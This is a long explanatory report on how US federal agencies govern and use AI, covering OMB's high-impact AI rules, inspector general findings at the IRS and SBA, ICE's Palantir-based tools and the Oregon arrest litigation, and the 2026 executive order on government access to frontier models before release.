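When GAO does get evidence, its findings can favor DOGE. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no sign that DOGE staff used any of the systems they had requested between April 16 and July 25, 2025, the period it examined. But the finding does not cover the best-known allegation there, an employee's claim to Congress that DOGE staff gained unlawful access in March. The board says its inspector general is investigating.

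NOAA's general counsel justified its refusal by arguing that GAO could not conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that two of the six agencies had challenged GAO's authority to investigate. NOAA's objection has some basis, because the law mentions requests from committees and not from individual members. But the law also lets GAO start an evaluation on its own initiative, so GAO could adopt a minority request as its own.

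When an agency refuses to give GAO records, GAO can formally demand them, report the refusal to Congress and then sue. The president or his budget director can block a suit over some records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. GAO has been cautious about going to court since 2002, when a judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. The judge held that GAO's head had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017, which should help in a new case but may not fully answer that objection.

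The Democrats who requested the audit were in the minority, but their party won the House in the November midterms. Once the new House organizes, Democratic chairs could get around NOAA's argument more simply by repeating the request on behalf of their committees.

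## Rules for AI in civilian agencies and how they are kept

Civilian agencies also have rules specifically for AI, though the humanities lawsuit was not decided under them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued the main ones in April 2025, the month DOGE ended the grants. They require agencies to test and assess any AI that strongly influences serious decisions about people. In September 2026, inspectors general reported that the tax service and the Small Business Administration had not met all of these requirements, and both agencies promised to do so.

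### The memoranda of 2025

The Office of Management and Budget published two memos on April 3, 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. In the White House (2025) announcement, the office's technology chief, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

OMB's memo on how agencies use AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster, appoint a chief AI officer and apply safeguards to the riskiest uses. It does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its safeguards.

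The memo on purchases, M-25-22, mostly concerns contracts. It gave agencies 200 days to adopt terms on ownership and the use of government data, according to FEDmanager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*. A third memo, from December 2025, carries out the president's order against "woke" AI. GSA's draft contract clause has the same aim. The memo requires suppliers to document how they trained and tested a language model and to hand over their acceptable use policies, GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reported. The memo expires after two years.

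No later memo appears to have replaced M-25-21. The government's personnel office was still interpreting it in August 2026, and the inspectors general used it as their standard a month later.

### What makes a use high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on a person's rights, privacy, job, housing, credit or access to government services, on health and safety, or on critical infrastructure and other important assets.

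OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreigners who want to enter the country, detecting fraud against government programs, and hiring or firing federal employees. An official can decide that a particular use is not high-impact by explaining the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The officer has to send the explanation to OMB only on request, but the agency must publish a summary of it.

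Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis." The memo says that AI can create risks even if it "merely informs" a decision, and it allows a use to be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But an agency can avoid the label by arguing that the model was only one input among several. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said that whether AI is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell," according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be harder to evade, though it could also cover a tool that only corrects spelling in denial letters.

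In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. It reasoned that the model's output is usually not a principal basis for the decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic," and then adopts the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that the office wanted to help agencies it considered "overly cautious." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a model could summarize and recommend candidates without any of the safeguards required for high-impact AI.

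His objection is strongest for the applicants whose files nobody reads. Suppose a model ranks 600 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 30 files. The official may have chosen independently among those 30, but the model in effect rejected the other 570. Under the personnel office's reasoning, this use would be exempt only if someone also reviewed the files at the bottom of the list.

### What an agency must do before and after deployment

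If a lending agency wants a model to flag loans for possible fraud and accepts that this use is high-impact, OMB requires it to test the model first under realistic conditions. If the supplier will not share the code, the agency can send the model test questions and examine the answers.

The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, and possible harm to privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk. That signature could help in a dispute like the one over the humanities grants, where the government and the acting chair disagreed about who had decided.

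Once the model is running, the agency must monitor it for errors and harm, train the staff who use it, and provide suitable human oversight. A borrower whom the model wrongly flags should get a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate." The agency must also let users and the public comment on the system where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document all of this. An agency that cannot comply must safely stop using the AI. There are two ways around the requirements:

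- **A waiver.** The chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a specific system after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must tell OMB within 30 days, and must recertify the waiver every year.
- **A pilot.** A trial of limited size and length is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks it centrally. The people affected should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

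The memo sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline and keeps the system running. OMB can ask about compliance in its reviews, but enforcement of the duty to stop using the system depends mostly on the agency itself.

### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which OMB issued in March 2024 under the Biden administration. The Trump administration merged the older memo's two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one. Both memos require agencies to test and monitor AI systems, complete impact assessments, and stop using systems that fall short. Brookings, a research institute, saw the new memos as a sign of continuity, while the Federation of American Scientists described the 2025 approach as more flexible and agency-driven.

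The 2025 memo dropped the 2024 memo's requirement that agencies notify people when the use of AI led to a decision against them. This matters for accountability because a borrower, though still able to appeal a refusal, may not know to question the model's role in it.

### The public inventories

Agencies must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses. Congress put this duty into law in 2022, so OMB cannot cancel it by memo. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out what an entry contains: the problem the AI should solve, its expected benefits and outputs, its stage of development, the supplier, and whether it uses personal information. For a fully deployed high-impact use, the agency must also answer questions about testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals. Most of these questions are multiple-choice, so a reader may learn that a test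 took place but not what the results were.

Like the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are national security systems elsewhere and most basic and applied research. Agencies may report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports and writing code, unless a particular use is high-impact. They may also withhold entries that the Freedom of Information Act would protect from disclosure, but not to hide inefficiency or violations of law, or to avoid embarrassment.

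The latest edition, which OMB last updated on April 14, 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that 1,818 of the listed uses were deployed or in a pilot.

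News reports put the growth in AI entries since 2024 at either 105 or 70 percent, depending on whether they count 1,757 or 2,133 entries for that year. Neither rate is a good measure of how quickly agencies adopted AI. NASA, for example, went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began reporting research projects it had previously left out.

FedScoop calculated that high-impact uses made up 12 percent of the 2025 list, compared with about 16 percent under the two older labels. This drop overstates the retreat, because the 2025 share would be about 14 percent without NASA, which has a single high-impact use, and the number of uses with a risk label rose from roughly 340 to 445. The 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out are more worrying. Agencies often ruled them out by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some agencies also removed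 the label around the April deadline, which ended their duty to comply or stop using the AI, though they may have been correcting mistakes.

The inventories reveal some uses that the public would otherwise be unlikely to learn about. For example, the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, lists tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity. The public learned of DOGE's similar use of ChatGPT only through a lawsuit. A grant recipient could learn from the health department's entries that such a tool exists, but not what instructions it follows or whether an official checks its answers. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* complained that the descriptions are typically one sentence long.

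### The tax service's undocumented checks

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI to help select tax returns for audit and to answer taxpayers' questions. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, published a report on the agency's high-impact AI on September 28, 2026. One of the five cases it described had documents explaining how staff had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

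IRS managers told TIGTA that they had checked the data in each case but "did not prioritize documenting" the checks or setting standard procedures. They may well have done the checks, but an auditor cannot tell an unrecorded check from one that never happened. Five cases are also too few to give a reliable failure rate. Records matter more when experienced people leave. About 22,000 employees left the IRS between April and July 2025, according to MeriTalk, and some of them may have been the only people who knew about a test.

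Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had also not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses it had deployed "as of November 2026," about seven months after OMB's deadline. Under M-25-21, agencies had to stop using noncompliant systems unless they had a waiver. The wording of the IRS's promise suggests that it kept using at least some of them.

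The public inventory would not have revealed most of this. In a March 2026 report, GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS as of June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research. GAO also found that the full list, including the unpublished uses, was incomplete. Some of this secrecy is justified, because revealing how the IRS chooses returns to audit could help people cheat on their taxes. But it leaves inspectors as almost the only outsiders who can examine the unpublished systems.

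### The Small Business Administration's missing rules

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, had done much less than the IRS. Its inspector general found that it had taken "initial steps" but lacked most of the required structure, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The table compares the findings with the deadlines that follow from OMB's instructions.

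| Requirement | Due | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convene an AI governance board | July 2, 2025 | Not convened; charter unfinished |
| Publish an AI strategy and compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | Neither finalized |
| Adopt a policy on generative AI | December 29, 2025 | None |
| Publish the 2025 inventory | January 28, 2026 | Published in March, without a fraud detection pilot |
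| Apply safeguards to high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | No process for identifying high-impact uses |

The missing pilot was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. It appears to be the project for which the SBA signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir in January. SBA managers told the inspector general that it was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and his view is supported by OMB's list, which includes both loan decisions and the detection of fraud in government services. A flag could lead to an investigation of a business owner who did nothing wrong.

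The SBA could have made a better argument by calling its use of AI a pilot. M-25-21 exempts pilots from the safeguards, so the agency might not have owed a full impact assessment yet. But its chief AI officer would still have had to certify the pilot and track it centrally, and the inventory rules cover pilots too.

The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which will stay open until it supplies evidence that it has carried them out. Its history gives some reason to doubt that it will. MeriTalk reported that the agency published no inventories from 2021 through 2024, although FedScoop notes that it had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud since 2021. There is no public sign that OMB penalized it for the missing inventories.

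### Staff cuts and the time for human review

Human oversight needs people with enough time to do it. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

Rojas works on computer systems and was not proposing that a model decide who gets food aid. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and to run alone only on well-analyzed networks with continuous monitoring. He also favored more regulation of AI. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop and said that whoever hands over control remains responsible for the consequences. The shortage Rojas described also exists at the IRS, where GAO found that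 cuts had left too few skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. TIGTA (2025) reported that Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for the lost staff.

Human review can quickly become a formality as a model produces more recommendations for the same staff to check. In a hypothetical benefits office, 100 reviewers each spend six hours a day checking a model's recommendations. If the model produces 2,000 a day, the reviewers have an average of 18 minutes for each one.

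| Reviewers | Recommendations per day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 18 minutes |
| 75 | 2,000 | 13 minutes 30 seconds |
| 75 | 4,000 | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 75 | 8,000 | 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| 50 | 20,000 | 54 seconds |

Cutting a quarter of the staff reduces the time for each case by only a quarter. The model has a larger effect because it can produce many times more work in the same hours. In the last row, a reviewer has less than a minute to read a file, compare it with the recommendation and decide whether to disagree.

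The office could instead keep the 18 minutes per case and check fewer cases. Its 75 reviewers could properly check 1,500 of the 8,000 daily recommendations, or about 19 percent. If the office chose those cases at random and the model was wrong 2 percent of the time, reviewers would see about 30 errors a day, enough to notice a serious problem with the model. But about 130 people a day would still receive a wrong decision that nobody had checked.

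Reviewers would do better to concentrate on decisions that hurt someone. If a fifth of the 8,000 recommendations were denials, the same 75 people could spend almost 17 minutes on each denial. The office would then approve some applications it should have refused, which costs money but is usually easier to correct than cutting off a family's income. This would work less well for fraud detection, where mistaken approvals are the main concern.

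The shortage of time also weakens the personnel office's argument about hiring. The office excuses AI from the high-impact safeguards because an official independently reviews the evidence, but M-25-21 does not require agencies to record how long the review takes. A reviewer who spends 54 seconds on each file and almost never disagrees with the model is probably not reviewing independently. Agencies could check for this by logging the time spent on each file and how often reviewers overrule the model.

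Agencies might not keep the records needed to check this. National Archives guidance from August 2026 exempts AI used for "personal convenience" from the rules on retaining records (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). That is sensible for an employee polishing an email, but a hurried reviewer who asks a chatbot to summarize a 60-page file might also call it a convenience, even if the summary determines the result. The summary should still count as a record under the archives' rule on AI material used for decisions, but the reviewer may be the only person who knows it exists.

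### When OMB both writes and enforces the rules

OMB has advantages as an enforcer. It helps set agencies' budgets, can revise its instructions much faster than Congress can pass a law, and receives information from the whole government. But it works for a president who wants agencies to adopt AI quickly. Faster adoption is also one of M-25-21's goals, so OMB has little reason to insist that an agency switch off a useful system to comply with the memo.

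The inspectors general supply some of the missing pressure. OMB's rules helped them by giving them specific things to check, such as whether a test record exists or a board has met. The SBA's inspector general could also judge the fraud pilot against a written definition rather than his own opinion of what is risky. Both audits got further than GAO's audit of DOGE, in which the SBA did not respond.

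The rules have therefore produced better evidence about agencies' AI, and probably some better paperwork, but they have been much less effective at stopping a system that does not comply. Only the agency, OMB or the president can switch off a model while its assessments are unfinished. The inspectors general whom Trump dismissed in January 2025 included the SBA's, Hannibal Ware. His former office still produced a critical report 20 months later, though his successors know they could be dismissed too.

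## AI in immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses large language models to sort tips from the public and to find addresses in criminal records. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), listed both uses in the AI inventory it released in January 2026 but did not name the models. ICE's face recognition app and some of its other well-known tools rely on older methods, though press accounts often group them with the language models as AI. The difference matters for accountability because the usage policies of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI cover only tools that run on their models.

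### Which tools use a language model

| Tool | What an officer gets from it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Tip processing | A summary of each tip and a suggested category | Large language model |
| ELITE | Addresses from rap sheets and warrants, shown with other data on a map | Large language model for extracting addresses; unclear for the rest |
| Mobile Fortify | Possible matches for a face the officer has photographed | Computer vision |
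| Hurricane Score | A prediction of whether someone ICE monitors outside detention will break the rules | Predictive risk model |

Palantir supplies the first two tools. FedScoop noted that the company had never before appeared in DHS's AI inventory, although it had long been thought to work for the department. The Japanese firm NEC supplies the face matching in Mobile Fortify, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* describes the Hurricane Score.

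Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS classed 35 of its law enforcement AI uses as high-impact, the label that triggers testing and impact assessments. Mobile Fortify has this label (DHS, *Mobile Fortify*), but tip processing and ELITE do not.

Two larger Palantir systems are harder to classify because no public evidence establishes that a language model performs the main functions of either. One stores ICE's investigative case files. The other, ImmigrationOS, is a $30 million platform that ICE ordered in April 2025 to help decide whom to deport first and to track people who leave the country on their own.

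ICE bought ImmigrationOS without competition, saying that the need was urgent and that only Palantir could deliver it. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026), published on a little-known news site, reports that ICE also canceled a competition for a system that tracks visa screening in October 2026 and moved the work to Palantir. A competition usually produces a public list of what the agency wants the software to do, so outsiders learn less when ICE skips one.

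### How ICE sorts a tip

People can report suspected crimes and immigration violations to ICE online. DHS's inventory entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, says that a commercial language model inside Palantir's software writes a short summary of each tip in English, whatever the tip's language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. An analyst sees the summary before the details and can act sooner on tips in urgent categories. ICE has used the tool since May 2, 2025.

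The fixed list is a sensible limit, but the summary is free text. Suppose a tenant writes in Spanish that her landlord is threatening to report the whole building to ICE unless everyone pays more rent. The summary should describe extortion by the landlord, but it might instead describe a building full of people without legal status. An analyst who does not read Spanish would have to click a button for a translation to notice the mistake. Otherwise, the tip could go to a field office as a lead about the tenants.

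DHS rates this use as not high-impact, presumably because an analyst reviews each tip before anyone acts on it. The rating is reasonable if analysts read every tip in full soon after it arrives. But if the model puts a tip about a trafficked child in a less urgent category, that tip may wait. The entry gives no figure for how often analysts change the suggested category.

It also names Palantir as the supplier and describes the models only as "commercially available," so the public cannot tell which developer's usage policy applies or whether they are frontier models.

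OpenAI's public policy prohibits automating high-stakes decisions about migration or law enforcement without human review, so a tool whose output is reviewed by an attentive analyst would comply. Anthropic's policy prohibits tracking a person's location without consent. Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had turned down some surveillance requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement. Both policies probably allow sorting tips. Finding people's current addresses for arrests is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, though a developer can agree to different terms with government customers.

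### ELITE and the arrests in Oregon

ELITE stands for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. Its DHS inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, lists only one use for the language model, which is extracting addresses from untidy documents such as rap sheets and warrants. Officers have used the program since June 2025.

The ELITE program maps possible deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address, as 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* first reported in January 2026. Some of the address data comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, according to a leaked manual described in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. ICE also plans to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars for records to feed into a Palantir system, according to *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data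 to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026). Current law does little to restrict such purchases.

The best evidence of how officers use ELITE comes from a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarizes the testimony and Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's opinion. An officer described ELITE as "kind of like Google Maps," with markers for people who had an "immigration nexus." The term could cover any earlier contact with immigration authorities, so the map could include people who had since become citizens.

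On October 30, 2025, officers went to an apartment complex in Woodburn, a town with many farmworkers, after their Portland office sent "intelligence." One officer called the site "target rich" in a group chat because several vehicles there were linked to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. Officers read out license plates at random to a colleague, who checked them in a database. They saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list and followed it without confirming who was driving. An officer then photographed a woman whom the court calls M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through the Mobile Fortify app. The first search returned only a "similar person" and the second returned someone else, but ICE still arrested her.

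An immigration officer may arrest someone without a warrant only if the person is likely to escape before the officer can get one. In February 2026, federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE officers in Oregon had a practice of making warrantless arrests without assessing whether the person was likely to escape. He ordered the officers to stop and to document every warrantless arrest, with a report every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government appealed in April.

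Most of the steps that led to the arrest did not need a language model. Plate checks and face matching use other methods, and officers chose which van to follow. The court heard that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate," but this does not show whether the model misread addresses or the records were old.

The testimony casts doubt on how DHS classified the program. DHS first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then decided it was not, reasoning that its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and that officers check them before acting. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) argues that this description conflicts with the reported use of ELITE to pick areas for raids. Both accounts could be accurate if DHS was describing only the language model while officers were using the map. In that case, DHS's assessment left out the part of ELITE most likely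 to affect where officers make arrests.

ICE has also been lax about who can open the dossiers. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026) that new deportation officers got the app on their phones before passing full background checks (*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*). Loftus also reported that the government had never published the privacy assessment the law requires for ELITE.

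### The department's case for the tools

DHS argues that the tools save officers time and give them better leads, and that people make the decisions. Copying addresses out of thousands of rap sheets is slow, and a correct address makes officers less likely to go to the wrong home. A tip line that receives reports in many languages needs a way to find the urgent ones. Congress wrote the laws that make people deportable, and an agency that enforces them should not have to do its paperwork by hand.

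The claim that officers verify the software's leads is the weak point. In Oregon, an ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, a target that gives officers a reason to accept poor leads. The government's lawyers pointed to a January 2026 memo in which ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told agents to assess and record the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. Judge Kasubhai doubted that officers on the street were following it.

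### Revoking students' visas over their posts

Less is known about the State Department's use of AI to review foreign students' posts. On March 6, 2025, the department launched "Catch and Revoke," a program to cancel the visas of students it considered "pro-Hamas," according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. Axios, citing officials, reported that day that AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of visa holders. No public document appears to identify the software, confirm that it used a language model, or give the number of visas it helped revoke.

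The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued later that month, arguing that the government was deporting noncitizens for their opinions. At the trial in July 2025, ICE official Peter Hatch testified that a team of analysts had searched thousands of names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists critics of Israel. The analysts wrote reports on more than a hundred people. Hatch described people working from a list, which is not evidence that the government used a model to read anyone's posts.

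Judge William Young ruled for the professors on September 30, 2025, finding in his *Deportation Ruling* (2025) that officials at the State Department and DHS had acted together "intentionally to chill" the free speech of noncitizen members of the two associations. He later held the policy unlawful but did not grant the full injunction the plaintiffs wanted, so both sides appealed, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Files Notice of Cross-Appeal*. The government was still filing briefs on October 29, 2026. In August, Judge Noël Wise reached a similar conclusion in a California case brought by Stanford's student newspaper. She wrote of free speech that "it is not the government's to take" (quoted in Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

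The government told Young that it had revoked visas in response to national security threats, not because of students' views, Law360 reported. It also argued that the First Amendment does not protect noncitizens in the same way as citizens, according to The Harvard Crimson. *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952) gives that argument some support, because the Supreme Court let the government deport former members of the Communist Party. But in 1945 the Court had held that foreigners living in the country have freedom of speech.

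Young's and Wise's rulings concern why the government acted, so they would apply whether an analyst or a model found the post. A third case challenges the technology more directly. In a May 2026 complaint published by EFF (2026), three labor unions allege that the government uses AI to monitor the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for opinions it dislikes. In March, the government asked the judge to dismiss an earlier version of the complaint, and the two sides have argued over whether the unions have standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue. The plaintiffs in *Clapper*, the 2013 surveillance case, lost because they lacked standing. If the unions establish it, they could demand documents that identify the software.

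The largest action against students probably involved no language model. In spring 2025, ICE terminated the records of thousands of foreign students in the database that tracks their legal status. Officials later said in court that they had run about 1.3 million names through an FBI crime database. Some of the matches were for minor offenses or dropped charges. ICE restored the records that April, but a lawsuit over the terminations continues, and a judge refused to dismiss it in March 2026, according to The PIE News' *US court rejects Trump bid to dismiss lawsuit over visa revocations* (2026).

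### The cuts to DHS's complaint offices

Congress created three offices inside DHS to hear complaints. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated abuses across the department and helped oversee its use of face recognition. One ombudsman inspected immigration detention centers, and another dealt with problems in applications for visas, green cards and citizenship. In March 2025, DHS moved to abolish nearly all of their roughly 300 jobs. A spokeswoman said the offices often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations." According to ProPublica, the closure froze about 600 civil rights cases.

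Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights and two other groups sued, arguing that DHS could not abolish three offices that Congress had required. The department then said that all three still existed and would carry out their legal duties. The lawsuit therefore helped keep the offices open, but DHS began rebuilding them with far fewer people.

People can file complaints again, but it is unclear how many now lead to an investigation. Even at full strength, the civil rights office could only investigate and recommend changes, not release a detainee or correct a database. But it could notice when many complaints concerned the same tool, which a lawyer with one client cannot easily do. The detention ombudsman could send inspectors into a facility unannounced, but that takes staff. A new administration may reasonably merge offices whose work overlaps with the inspector general's, but DHS cut these offices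 before anyone else had taken over their cases.

### How the use of a model comes to light

ICE does not have to tell people that a model helped find them. An arrest report normally describes what officers saw and did, not the software that led them there. In immigration court, the government mainly has to prove that someone is a foreigner with no right to stay, and that person has no general right to obtain the government's documents. Under *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), judges usually admit evidence even if the arrest was unlawful, so how ICE found someone seldom comes up. The government does not provide a lawyer for people who cannot afford one.

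Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues suggest that a law on computer matching may require agencies to notify people and let them check their data before acting on it. They found no clear sign that ICE had done so for ELITE, but were unsure whether the law applies. It probably does not apply, because it mostly covers benefit programs and federal payrolls, and it is part of the Privacy Act, which protects only citizens and permanent residents.

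In Oregon, the information came out through habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge decides whether a detention is lawful. M-J-M-A-'s lawyers filed a petition on the day of her arrest, and ICE moved her to a detention center in Washington State the same day. The next day, Judge Kasubhai ordered the officers involved to appear in person and testify. ICE released her within days. Many judges would have treated the case as over, but Kasubhai went ahead with the hearing. Her lawyers said the government's responses were still incomplete after the deadline, and they had to file a motion to compel it to hand over documents. The testimony may have been the first time ICE disclosed in court that it used ELITE.

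This route works only if a lawyer reaches the detained person quickly and the judge wants to hear from the officers. A Freedom of Information Act request does not require a detained client, but it is slower. The advocacy group Just Futures Law had to sue ICE for records on its Palantir tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant rights lawyers file lawsuit over Palantir's ELITE*.

A proposed class action in Maine alleges that DHS agents compiled dossiers on people who had observed ICE operations and stored the dossiers in Palantir's case management system, as McKay (2026) reported in *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database*. Even if the allegations are true, agents could have written the files by hand. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs could use discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, to ask who created each file, with what software, and which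 officers opened it.

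## Government access to models before their release

ICE sorts tips with a commercially available language model. Since April 2026, some federal agencies have also had access to frontier models before their public release, mainly because the newest models are very good at hacking.

The government now buys from AI developers, tests their unreleased models, oversees their safety promises and investigates their conduct. Each role is legitimate, and other industries have similar arrangements. The Pentagon, for example, buys aircraft from companies whose airliners another federal agency certifies. But one role can distort another, which can weaken accountability. An agency that badly wants a model has a reason to overlook its developer's safety failures, and a company under investigation has a reason not to ask what a government customer is doing with its model.

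Judge Rita Lin relied on a similar distinction in August, when she held that the measures against Anthropic were "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power."

### Agencies' use of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials held "productive and constructive" talks about working together on the model.

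The court also cited news reports from around that time that OMB was setting up protocols to let agencies begin using Mythos, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude only weeks earlier.

On March 26, Lin had suspended the president's order to stop using Anthropic's products, so NASA was free to use Mythos. The NSA's use is harder to explain because the agency is part of the Pentagon, whose designation of Anthropic under the 2018 supply chain act was still in effect. The Pentagon had allowed 180 days to remove the company's products, but a transition period is normally for phasing out old products, not installing new ones.

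Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage by Anthropic. She noted that the government's lawyers had submitted nothing to explain why it would want to work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. She drew the same conclusion from Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

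The government could answer that an agency may distrust a supplier and still need its tool. Running Mythos on a copy of the agency's code, on an isolated machine, is much less risky than relying on Claude during a military operation. Without the model, the agency could also miss flaws that foreign hackers might find. This is a reasonable defense of the NSA, but it undermines the Pentagon's broader policy, which required staff to remove Anthropic's products from every system regardless of how risky each use was.

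### The executive order of June 2

Concerns about Mythos led to an executive order on frontier models, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as reported in GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

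Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he canceled the event because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI. TechTarget reported that the earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model. On June 2, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, without a ceremony.

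The table summarizes the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

| Question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those the NSA director designates as "covered frontier models," after consulting other officials |
| What does the government test? | Advanced cyber capabilities, using classified benchmarks |
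| Who gets early access? | "The Federal Government," with no list of agencies |
| For how long? | Up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners" |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Organizations that the developer and the government choose together |
| What must the government publish? | Nothing |
| May agencies use the model operationally during this period? | The order does not settle this; it leaves limits on use to a later framework |
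| Must developers take part? | No; the order rules out a mandatory license or permit |

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. The government could therefore have the model much more than 30 days before the public does. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and other press accounts instead count the 30 days back from public release.

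The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework. The White House reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* by the blogger Goryachev (2026). The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, so outsiders cannot check what it contains about government use of the models.

### The difference between testing a model and using it

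The order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate." Agencies are clearly meant to use these models for defense at some point, but the order does not specify whether they may start during the testing period.

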